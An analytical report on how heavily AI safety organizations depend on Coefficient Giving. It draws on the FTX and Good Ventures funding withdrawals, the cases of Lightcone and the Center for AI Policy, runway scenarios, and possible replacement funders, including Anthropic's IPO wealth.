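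Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that this was around half of what the Future Fund had given it, and that legal fees had used up another 15%. Lightcone therefore kept about 35% of the money. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organization paid the settlement, mostly as an advance on future grants. Losing one funder therefore also cut Lightcone's income from another, because Tallinn would give Lightcone only half of what SFF's assessors recommended until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million.

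Larger charities also had to repay money. Effective Ventures, the British charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned $4.2 million it had received from FTX in 2022, according to a Charity Commission report quoted in *habryka's quick takes*.

### Who helped FTX's grantees?

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), it announced a pause on most new grants aimed at the long-term future, including those for AI safety. It kept its existing promises and continued to make urgent grants that seemed clearly good enough.

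Open Philanthropy also invited FTX grantees in its own focus areas to apply for help, including those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* warned that its standards were likely to rise and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. Open Philanthropy also decided against a general guarantee to cover grantees if FTX's estate demanded money back. A guarantee might have been cheap, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that it could also have encouraged the estate to sue, because Open Philanthropy would then have paid on the grantees' behalf.

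Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans after losing FTX money. It listed its grants to affected organizations among its other grants, so its total support for those affected is unclear.

The new funders that appeared were small. A survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 listed five new grantmakers that year, including Manifund's regranting programme and Lightcone's Lightspeed Grants. Four of them together planned to give $8.5–9.7 million across several causes, less than a third of what FTX had given to AI safety alone. Some of the new funders' money came from existing donors such as Tallinn. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications.

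There seems to be no public list of FTX grantees that closed. Some of the fund's money had gone to individuals and short projects, and their work could stop without any organization shutting down.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also stopped planning to enter new ones. Open Philanthropy gave $691 million in 2023, so those areas probably received less than $35 million a year.

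The announcement didn't list the areas Good Ventures would stop supporting. Participants in the discussion that followed named work on wild animals, on farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Good Ventures also stopped supporting the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, with close ties to AI safety. This excluded Lightcone from funding, even though community-building was only part of its work.

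Moskovitz said in the discussion that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress. He wanted to concentrate on fewer things, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. He also hoped that other donors would take over the areas he was leaving, so that one funder would no longer bear the whole burden.

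Good Ventures had told the affected grantees before the public announcement. Berger apologized to them for the unpleasant surprise and wrote that such heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk.

Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote that his team never decided whether to continue them because Good Ventures left the area first. The withdrawal therefore wasn't a judgement that the work was bad. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. He suspected that the benefit of each extra dollar fell faster there than at many other grantees, but thought many people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options.

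Late in 2024, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that over the previous year the organization had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had dropped. But those donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Without a list of which dropped groups found new money and which didn't, there is no way to calculate a success rate.

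Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 it became open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and to considering a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. A group that lost its funding in mid-2024 would have needed enough savings to last well over a year to benefit.

An exit grant can provide some of that time. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,866,559 exit grant for the Center for AI Safety's general support, according to Longterm Wiki. It's unclear how many months the grant covered, because there is no reliable figure for the center's budget at the time. The center was still winning grants from SFF in 2025.

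### How Lightcone replaced the money

Lightcone lost its funders one after another. Habryka estimated very roughly that the sources of two thirds of its 2022 funding had disappeared and that the FTX settlement would absorb another sixth, leaving one sixth.

Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

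By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next 12 months. At that rate, its cash would have lasted about 24 days. Two thirds of the planned spending was interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, because Lightcone had postponed one $1 million payment and a second was due in the same year. Habryka calculated that dismissing a third of the core staff and all the specialist programmers would reduce spending by only about 20%.

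His public appeal raised a little over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 helped cover the postponed interest. In all, Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations in 2025, almost exactly what it had asked for.

Lightcone also found paying customers. Lighthaven earned $1.8 million from events in 2024, compared with an expected $1 million, and about $3.2 million in 2025. Customers supplied about half of the $6.3 million that Lightcone took in that year.

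MATS, one of those customers, paid Lighthaven around $1.2 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of MATS's cash gifts that year. If the same share of MATS's rent came from Coefficient Giving, then about 18% of Lightcone's income came indirectly from a funder that wouldn't give it grants. MATS then decided to move to its own building.

At the end of 2025, Lightcone again had less than a month's money left, and Habryka expected to close the organization and sell Lighthaven unless he raised at least $1.4 million. Lightcone was still operating in July 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons.

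### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and by January 2025 it had ten staff. A few months later its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it hadn't been able to get money from traditional donors and would have to close unless it found more within 30 days.

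The Center for AI Policy didn't find enough funding and closed in mid-2025, about two years after it started. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, its staff wrote that they were winding down and described what they had finished in their "last normal week".

SFF had supported the center more than once. According to a participant in the discussion of Green-Lowe's appeal, the funders that declined to support it included Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund. The center's dependence ratio for Open Philanthropy was therefore zero, although a grant from Open Philanthropy might have saved it. A low ratio can mean either that a group has plenty of other donors or that the field's biggest funder turned it down.

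The center's staff and supporters disagreed about why it couldn't raise the money. Green-Lowe argued that funders spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. He also had little time to look for donors because, until October 2024, he wrote all the funding applications himself while managing the team and drafting model legislation.

A former employee agreed that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, but also blamed the center's own mistakes. The center had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members had left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee came to think that these problems mattered more than they had first seemed. The funders haven't explained their decisions in enough detail to settle the question.

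The center's legal form also made fundraising harder. It was a social welfare organization, so gifts to it weren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds couldn't easily give to it.

Other donors also had reason to treat the rejections as a warning. One reason given to the center was that a funder had heard from third parties that the center wasn't a valuable opportunity. A participant in the discussion advised people to donate only if they both had a good idea why so many funders had declined and disagreed with the funders' reasoning. Lightcone had an advantage here because a grantmaker at its former funder publicly praised its work.

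The reason a funder leaves can therefore affect how easily a group replaces the money. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving because their fortune had shrunk, their grantees could tell other donors that the decision had nothing to do with the quality of their work. A group that lost its grant after a poor review would find it much harder to persuade other donors.

### What research on other nonprofits has found

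In 1991 the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four signs that a charity would have to cut its services soon after a financial shock:

- It has low net assets compared with its revenue.
- It gets its revenue from few sources.
- It has low administrative costs, so it has little to cut before it must cut its programmes.
- It runs a deficit or only a small surplus.

They applied these measures to the tax returns of 4,730 American charities. A charity was "at risk" if it was in the worst fifth on any one measure, and "severely at risk" if it was in the worst fifth on all four.

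Tuckman and Chang didn't check whether the charities they classed as vulnerable later closed. Mark Hager tested their measures on arts organizations in 2001 and found that the measures helped explain closures among some kinds of group but not others.

The measures can be misleading for groups that rely on large multi-year grants. Redwood Research's 2024 deficit would have looked disastrous, but its savings could have covered more than two further years of spending at that rate. For a group like this, comparing savings and promised grants with future spending is more useful than looking at one year's deficit.

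A 2019 meta-analysis by ChiaKo Hung and Hager, which combined 258 estimates from 40 studies, found that nonprofits with more diverse revenue tended to be in better financial health, but the relationship was small. The relationship may also run partly in the other direction, since a healthy organization can find it easier to attract new funders.

These studies are weak evidence about the danger of relying on Coefficient Giving. Like the work of Chikoto and colleagues, most of them compare types of income, not individual funders. They also tend to measure outcomes such as surpluses and revenue stability, which don't show whether an organization survives losing its main donor.

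Losing a main funder could be either harder or easier for a young AI safety group to survive than for the average charity. The group can grow several times over on one grant, so its spending may rise far above what its earlier donors could pay. Its staff can often find well-paid work at AI companies, so the team might break up before its savings run out. But a research group that rents its office and buys computing time by the month can cut its costs faster than a charity with a mortgage.

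Lightcone and the Center for AI Policy both came within about a month of running out of money. Lightcone survived because donors answered its appeal and its venue was earning more. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a group's chances of survival depend heavily on whether it has another source of income that can grow quickly, a factor Tuckman and Chang's measures don't capture.

### Why the record may be misleading

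These cases probably make survival look more common than it is. An organization that is still running has reason to publish its finances because it wants donations. When a small project closes, there may be nobody left with time to explain what happened. The Center for AI Policy is unusually well documented because its director was writing a series of posts about how funders treat advocacy.

Lightcone was also unusually well placed to raise money from the public. LessWrong had around 3 million users a year, some of whom had become rich, and many donors said they were giving because the site had changed their careers or thinking. Lightcone also owned a building worth about $1 million next to Lighthaven, which it could have borrowed against. A lab that publishes technical papers may have only a few thousand readers and no property to borrow against.

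There is also some bias in the other direction, because a search for organizations in trouble misses groups that easily found another donor and didn't need a public appeal. Some of the grantees that Open Philanthropy passed on to other donors may be among them.

More importantly, losing Coefficient Giving would remove a larger share of funding than either earlier case did. Good Ventures' withdrawals affected less than 5% of its giving, so other donors could concentrate on a small number of groups. FTX's collapse was more serious, but it removed only about a quarter of the main funders' AI safety money, and Open Philanthropy could still help. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the main funders' giving in 2025, and if it stopped, its grantees would all be seeking new donors at the same time.

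## Which organizations would close if the money stopped?

Resolution, Kairos and MATS would probably close if Coefficient Giving stopped funding them and nobody took its place. Redwood Research, Epoch AI and several policy groups would probably survive but be much smaller. METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could carry on much as before. The timing would depend on whether Coefficient Giving still paid the grants it had promised.

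### Calculating runway

An organization's runway is the money it has or can still expect, divided by the amount it falls short each year:

Runway = (reserves + promised but unpaid grants) / (yearly costs − remaining yearly income)

Suppose a group spends $10 million a year, of which $8 million comes from Coefficient Giving and $2 million from other donors. Without Coefficient Giving, it would fall short by $8 million a year, so reserves of $4 million would last six months. If Coefficient Giving still paid the $12 million remaining on an existing grant, the group would have $16 million and could last two years.

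Cutting costs early helps a lot. If the group cuts its spending by 40%, to $6 million, the yearly gap halves and the $4 million lasts a year instead of six months. If it waits three months before cutting, it will have used $2 million, and the rest will last only another six months. To keep going indefinitely, it would have to cut its spending by 80%, the same as its dependence ratio, to the $2 million that other donors provide.

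Some reserves can't be used freely. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a group must return any part of a restricted grant that it hasn't spent or formally committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. A grant for one project therefore may not be available to pay other salaries. A board also has to hold back money for final pay and leases. If the group in the example sets aside $1 million for this, its reserves will last four and a half months instead of six.

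To stay open, an organization needs reserves that last longer than it takes to find new money. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* puts a typical investigation at one to three months, and one for a complex or multi-year grant at four to six. Approval takes another week or two. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities. An American nonprofit would therefore wait roughly two to four months in total for an ordinary grant and five to seven for a complex or multi-year one.

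Coefficient Giving has become faster since then. According to its September 2026 post, it approved its $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. But a group that had just lost Coefficient Giving's funding would have to apply to funders with far fewer staff than Coefficient Giving. Six months of runway would barely give it enough time to replace a large grant.

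### Four ways the money could stop

The same group would have very different prospects depending on how Coefficient Giving withdrew:

| What happens | Money available | Yearly gap | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments stop at once | $4M | $8M | 6 months |
| Coefficient Giving pays existing grants but renews none | $16M | $8M | 2 years |
| It leaves the group's area, pays what it owes and adds a $4M exit grant | $20M | $8M | 2.5 years |
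| It cuts every payment by 30% | $4M | $2.4M | 20 months |

In the last case, Coefficient Giving keeps paying $5.6 million a year. That income includes the $12 million it owed, so the $12 million doesn't count again as available money.

The money would probably stop immediately only in a disaster like the FTX bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving's promises are normally reliable, and more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approved later received funding. A fall in the couple's personal fortune wouldn't reduce the money already in donor-advised funds, because that money belongs to the charities that hold the accounts.

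If Coefficient Giving stopped renewing grants, grantees would have time to prepare, but many would run out of money around the same time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received a two-year grant in 2025, which would run out in 2027. The current grants to Redwood, Kairos, FAR.AI and BlueDot Impact would all end in 2028. Together, those four grants average about $78 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in total in its 2026 main round.

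In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work, which had made up less than 10% of its giving in any one field. It left no programme entirely. Good Ventures made this decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, so a good relationship with a grantmaker offers limited protection. With AI giving now at about $1 billion a year, a withdrawal of just under 10% could cost AI safety groups almost $100 million.

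A 30% cut across all grants would remove more money, about $300 million a year, but it would probably close fewer organizations. A group that gets 80% of its income from Coefficient Giving would lose 24% of its budget, and most groups could adjust to that. An even cut is also unlikely, because a funder with less to give would probably protect the grantees it thought strongest and drop others.

The effect also depends on which donors stop giving. If Good Ventures stopped but Coefficient Giving's staff stayed, the staff could still recommend grantees to their other donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving altogether, SFF and Lightcone Commons would also lose money, just as more groups applied to them.

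### Which organizations are in the most danger?

The table below assumes that no new donor appears. "Likely closure" means the organization would close or end its main programme. "Severe shrinkage" means it would lose around half its budget or more but continue some of its work, and "survival" means it would keep most of its budget.

| Organization | Payments stop at once | Existing grants paid, none renewed | Main reason | Confidence |
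|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Likely closure | Likely closure after it spends the base grant | It started with no other funder | Moderate |
| Kairos | Likely closure | Likely closure in 2028 | One grant pays for nearly all its growth | Moderate |
| MATS | Likely closure | Likely closure, date unknown | Other donors gave $880,000 in 2025 | Moderate |
| Redwood Research | Severe shrinkage | Severe shrinkage in 2028 | It ran on $2.9M in 2024 | Moderate |
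| Epoch AI | Severe shrinkage within about a year | Severe shrinkage in 2029 | It has paying clients | Moderate |
| FAR.AI | Severe shrinkage | Severe shrinkage in 2028 | It has several smaller funders | Low |
| BlueDot Impact | Severe shrinkage | Severe shrinkage in 2028 | Up to $42.5M came from unidentified sources | Low |
| CSET | Severe shrinkage | Severe shrinkage, date unknown | Other donors gave at least $2.4M in 2025 | Moderate |
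| GovAI | Severe shrinkage | Severe shrinkage, date unknown | About half its spending has other sources | Moderate |
| METR | Survival | Survival | Its named funders don't include Coefficient Giving | Moderate |
| MIRI | Survival | Survival | It has about three years of reserves | High |

MIRI is the easiest to classify because it publishes its reserves. It aims to keep at least two years' spending in hand. Its reserves at the end of 2025, the proceeds of the fundraiser, Moskovitz's gift and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor early in 2026 add up to about $26 million, which would cover more than three years of spending at its projected rate. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the new money, but MIRI does not need another gift from him soon.

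Redwood's position depends on how much it has already expanded. The roughly $6.5 million in net assets that ProPublica lists for the end of 2024 would last about ten weeks at $35 million a year. Redwood must have received money since then, so this isn't an estimate of its current runway. But if it has already hired dozens of people and signed contracts for computing, it couldn't quickly return to its 2024 budget.

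Epoch AI's *Funders* lists only a third of Epoch's new grant for October 2026, so Epoch may receive the money in yearly instalments. If so, it would keep about one year of the grant and lose the other $45 million if funding stopped immediately. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so client fees would probably support only a small part of the larger organization.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says diversified funding will help FAR.AI "weather funding environment changes". FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Donors other than Coefficient Giving probably promised it between $1.3 million and $6.3 million in 2025. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, the original 15 would cost $4.5 million. The other donors might therefore be able to fund the original team for a year, but not the larger one.

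GovAI would lose about half its budget. Its spending about doubled from 2024 to 2025, so it could return to roughly its 2024 size if its other income continued. CSET's last known large grant was meant to run until the end of 2025, so any shrinkage there may already have begun.

Resolution, Kairos and MATS have less other funding to rely on. Kairos's earlier known grant also came from Open Philanthropy. MATS could in theory run a much smaller programme, but its other donors' gifts would cover only about 21 fellows, and that excludes the cost of permanent staff and a building. The main uncertainty is when MATS would close, since it may have saved some of the $20.9 million it received that year.

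Horizon, 80,000 Hours, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research don't appear in the table because the published figures fit more than one outcome. Horizon might lose 40% of its grant money or nearly all of it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would lose about $5.8 million a year, but its total budget isn't known.

Very few groups say how long their money will last. Forethought, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, is an exception. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) said it had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026, though donations from the appeal may have extended that date. It didn't say how much of the money came from Coefficient Giving. Well-known organizations can also run short of money. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* reports that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, described itself as an established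 organization when it launched a public appeal with little time left.

Individuals and student groups would probably lose money fastest, and a count of closed organizations would not include these losses. Someone living on a career grant from BlueDot has no institution to rely on, and Kairos supports more than 100 university organizers who may have no other source of money. A tenured professor would be much safer, though the professor's research assistants might not be.

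### Could another funder take over?

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, proposes testing whether a field depends too much on one funder by asking whether another could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He thinks that for many Coefficient Giving grantees, in AI safety and elsewhere, no other funder could. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a fund, and he acknowledges that he could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

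Redwood is a demanding case because covering half of its new grant would take at least $17.5 million a year. The table uses Manifund's figures to show what share of each funder's expected 2026 giving that would be.

| Funder | Staff on AI safety | Share of 2026 giving needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | 7% | No way to apply, and it owns part of OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 18 | 9% | Its donors have to agree |
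| Macroscopic | 11 | 18% | Its grants go up to $15M |
| Astralis Foundation | 12 | 18% | It focuses on Europe and Asia |
| SFF | 10 | 27% | Its 2026 main round took over five months |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 | 39% | It relies on part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | 44% | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 88% | It mainly funds academics |
| BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 1–2 each | More than 100% | Their budgets are too small |

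Only Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could easily afford to fill the gap in Redwood's funding. The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, whose agents Redwood helped investigate after the Hugging Face breach, so taking its money would be awkward, which leaves Longview. SFF might be able to help, but if Moskovitz's contribution disappeared too, covering half of Redwood's grant would take 51% of SFF's remaining money.

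Smaller groups could more easily replace half of their Coefficient Giving money. Half of the known grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is about $2.9 million a year, and half of FAR.AI's is $4.8 million. Macroscopic, Longview and Astralis each have a budget large enough to cover either amount, although Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests. Longview and SFF already fund GovAI, so it could approach funders that know it.

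Lewars's test is too strict in one respect, because a group doesn't need a new majority funder if three donors can each supply a quarter of its budget. But it is also too lenient, because it is applied to one grantee at a time. Longview might be able to rescue Redwood if no other group lost its funding. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion a year stopped, the other main funders would have to more than double their combined $852 million to replace it while still supporting their current grantees.

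The other funders might also have too few staff to replace Coefficient Giving's grants. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The other funders have about 65 between them, which is the same ratio. If those 65 also had to give away Coefficient Giving's share, each person would be responsible for about $28 million. The other funders could hire some of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, but probably not within six months of a grantee losing its money.

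Large, well-known groups might get through this bottleneck first. In late 2025, three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical team were handling more than $140 million in grants a year, which is possible when many of the grants are large. Small projects take more work per dollar. When the platform grantmaking.ai gave out $1 million in summer 2026, reviewers chose 33 projects from 581 applications.

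Money for small projects arrives sooner. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, and on larger career grants in 12. Manifund can pay within days. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast "speculation grants". These sources could support a researcher or a small team through a funding gap, but SFF's speculation budgets total about $20 million, less than Kairos receives in a year.

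### Would Anthropic's shareholders fill the gap?

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 created easily enough wealth to replace Coefficient Giving. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Giving 1% of that to AI safety in one year would provide $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's entire forecast for its own AI funding in 2026.

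Other employees could add a great deal. About half of Anthropic's staff are in a scheme that matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company's own Public Benefit Fund holds about $80 billion more in shares, and first pledged $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers.

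Most of this money won't be available for some time. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but after the early selling periods they must set up sales in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), the largest release, about 3 billion shares, will come by 17 May 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO.

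Because of the delay, this money would help much more if Coefficient Giving stopped renewing grants than if it stopped all payments. If all payments had stopped at the beginning of December 2026, a group with six months of runway would run out at the beginning of June 2027, about two weeks after that release, and a new donor would still have to choose the group and make the grant. If Coefficient Giving only stopped renewing grants, Redwood, Kairos, FAR.AI and BlueDot would have funding until 2028, by which time most of the restrictions on selling should have ended.

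The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and their value changes with the share price. Some buyers paid $111.50 a share on the first day of trading, and the following Tuesday the price fell as low as $80.01. Across that range, the pledges would be worth $108 billion to $150 billion. If an employee who qualifies for the three-for-one match gives a dollar less than promised, charities lose four dollars.

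Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund says the money doesn't seem to have arrived. Donors can also get the tax benefit of a gift by putting shares in a donor-advised fund, then leave the money there for years, perhaps because they can't find anyone to help them choose grants. One estimate from inside Coefficient Giving put the number of people worldwide seriously evaluating AI safety grants at 30 to 60.

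Some organizations may have to refuse money from Anthropic's employees. The rules of METR and Astralis would exclude direct gifts. METR's published rule leaves unclear whether METR could accept their money through Longview's pooled funds if Longview's staff chose the recipient. A policy group that wants strict rules for AI companies would also find it harder to persuade officials, or its own supporters, that it was independent if it took the money.

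Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum fear that Anthropic's staff will favour technical research that fits the company's approach and neglect campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. That is plausible, since people tend to fund work they understand and believe in. But Anthropic's employees don't all agree, and a few wealthy dissenters could fund an entire advocacy group.

The new donors might also run short of money at the same time as Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. If that nonprofit helps fund Coefficient Giving's work, a collapse in AI shares would hurt both Coefficient Giving and the new donors.

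Coefficient Giving is already preparing its grantees for new donors. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This strategy makes sense if the new donations come, but if they don't, grantees will have higher costs and a larger gap to fill when their grants end. Something similar happened in 2022, when people left their jobs to do AI safety work because FTX's money seemed plentiful, then had to compete for the funding that remained after FTX collapsed.

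### Would several large funders be better?

Lewars would rather have two organizations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big, because if one made a mistake or left the field, a grantee could go to the other. His example of how much grantees depend on one funder is that organizations asked in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. Coefficient Giving's total giving is on track to double in 2026, though its AI giving is growing faster.

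Creating rival funders would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them from an existing one and add little capacity at first. Lewars points out that about 260,000 aid workers recently lost their jobs. Some would make good grantmakers, but they would help global health more than AI safety, where telling a good proposal from a bad one can take technical knowledge. Two funders may also pay for the same work without realizing it. They can avoid that by sharing their plans, as the funders on Lightcone Commons do when they split the cost of a project, but coordination takes time.

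A more worrying possibility is that some funder will back a harmful project. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they decide independently. The project then has a 10% chance of getting money with one funder, 27% with three, and 79% with fifteen. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any funder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the project gets money.

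Lewars replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that a single dominant one can make a harmful mistake with nobody to stop it. The number alone isn't very reassuring, given how quickly the risk rises. His better argument is that funders can consult each other before they act. SFF set up something similar in 2026, inviting nine outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 grants whose possible harms were in dispute. Their advice isn't binding, so a funder could still go ahead.

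The same arithmetic also favours good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project half the time, three funders deciding independently will all reject it only one time in eight. Having two more places to apply could keep a group with a few months of runway from closing.
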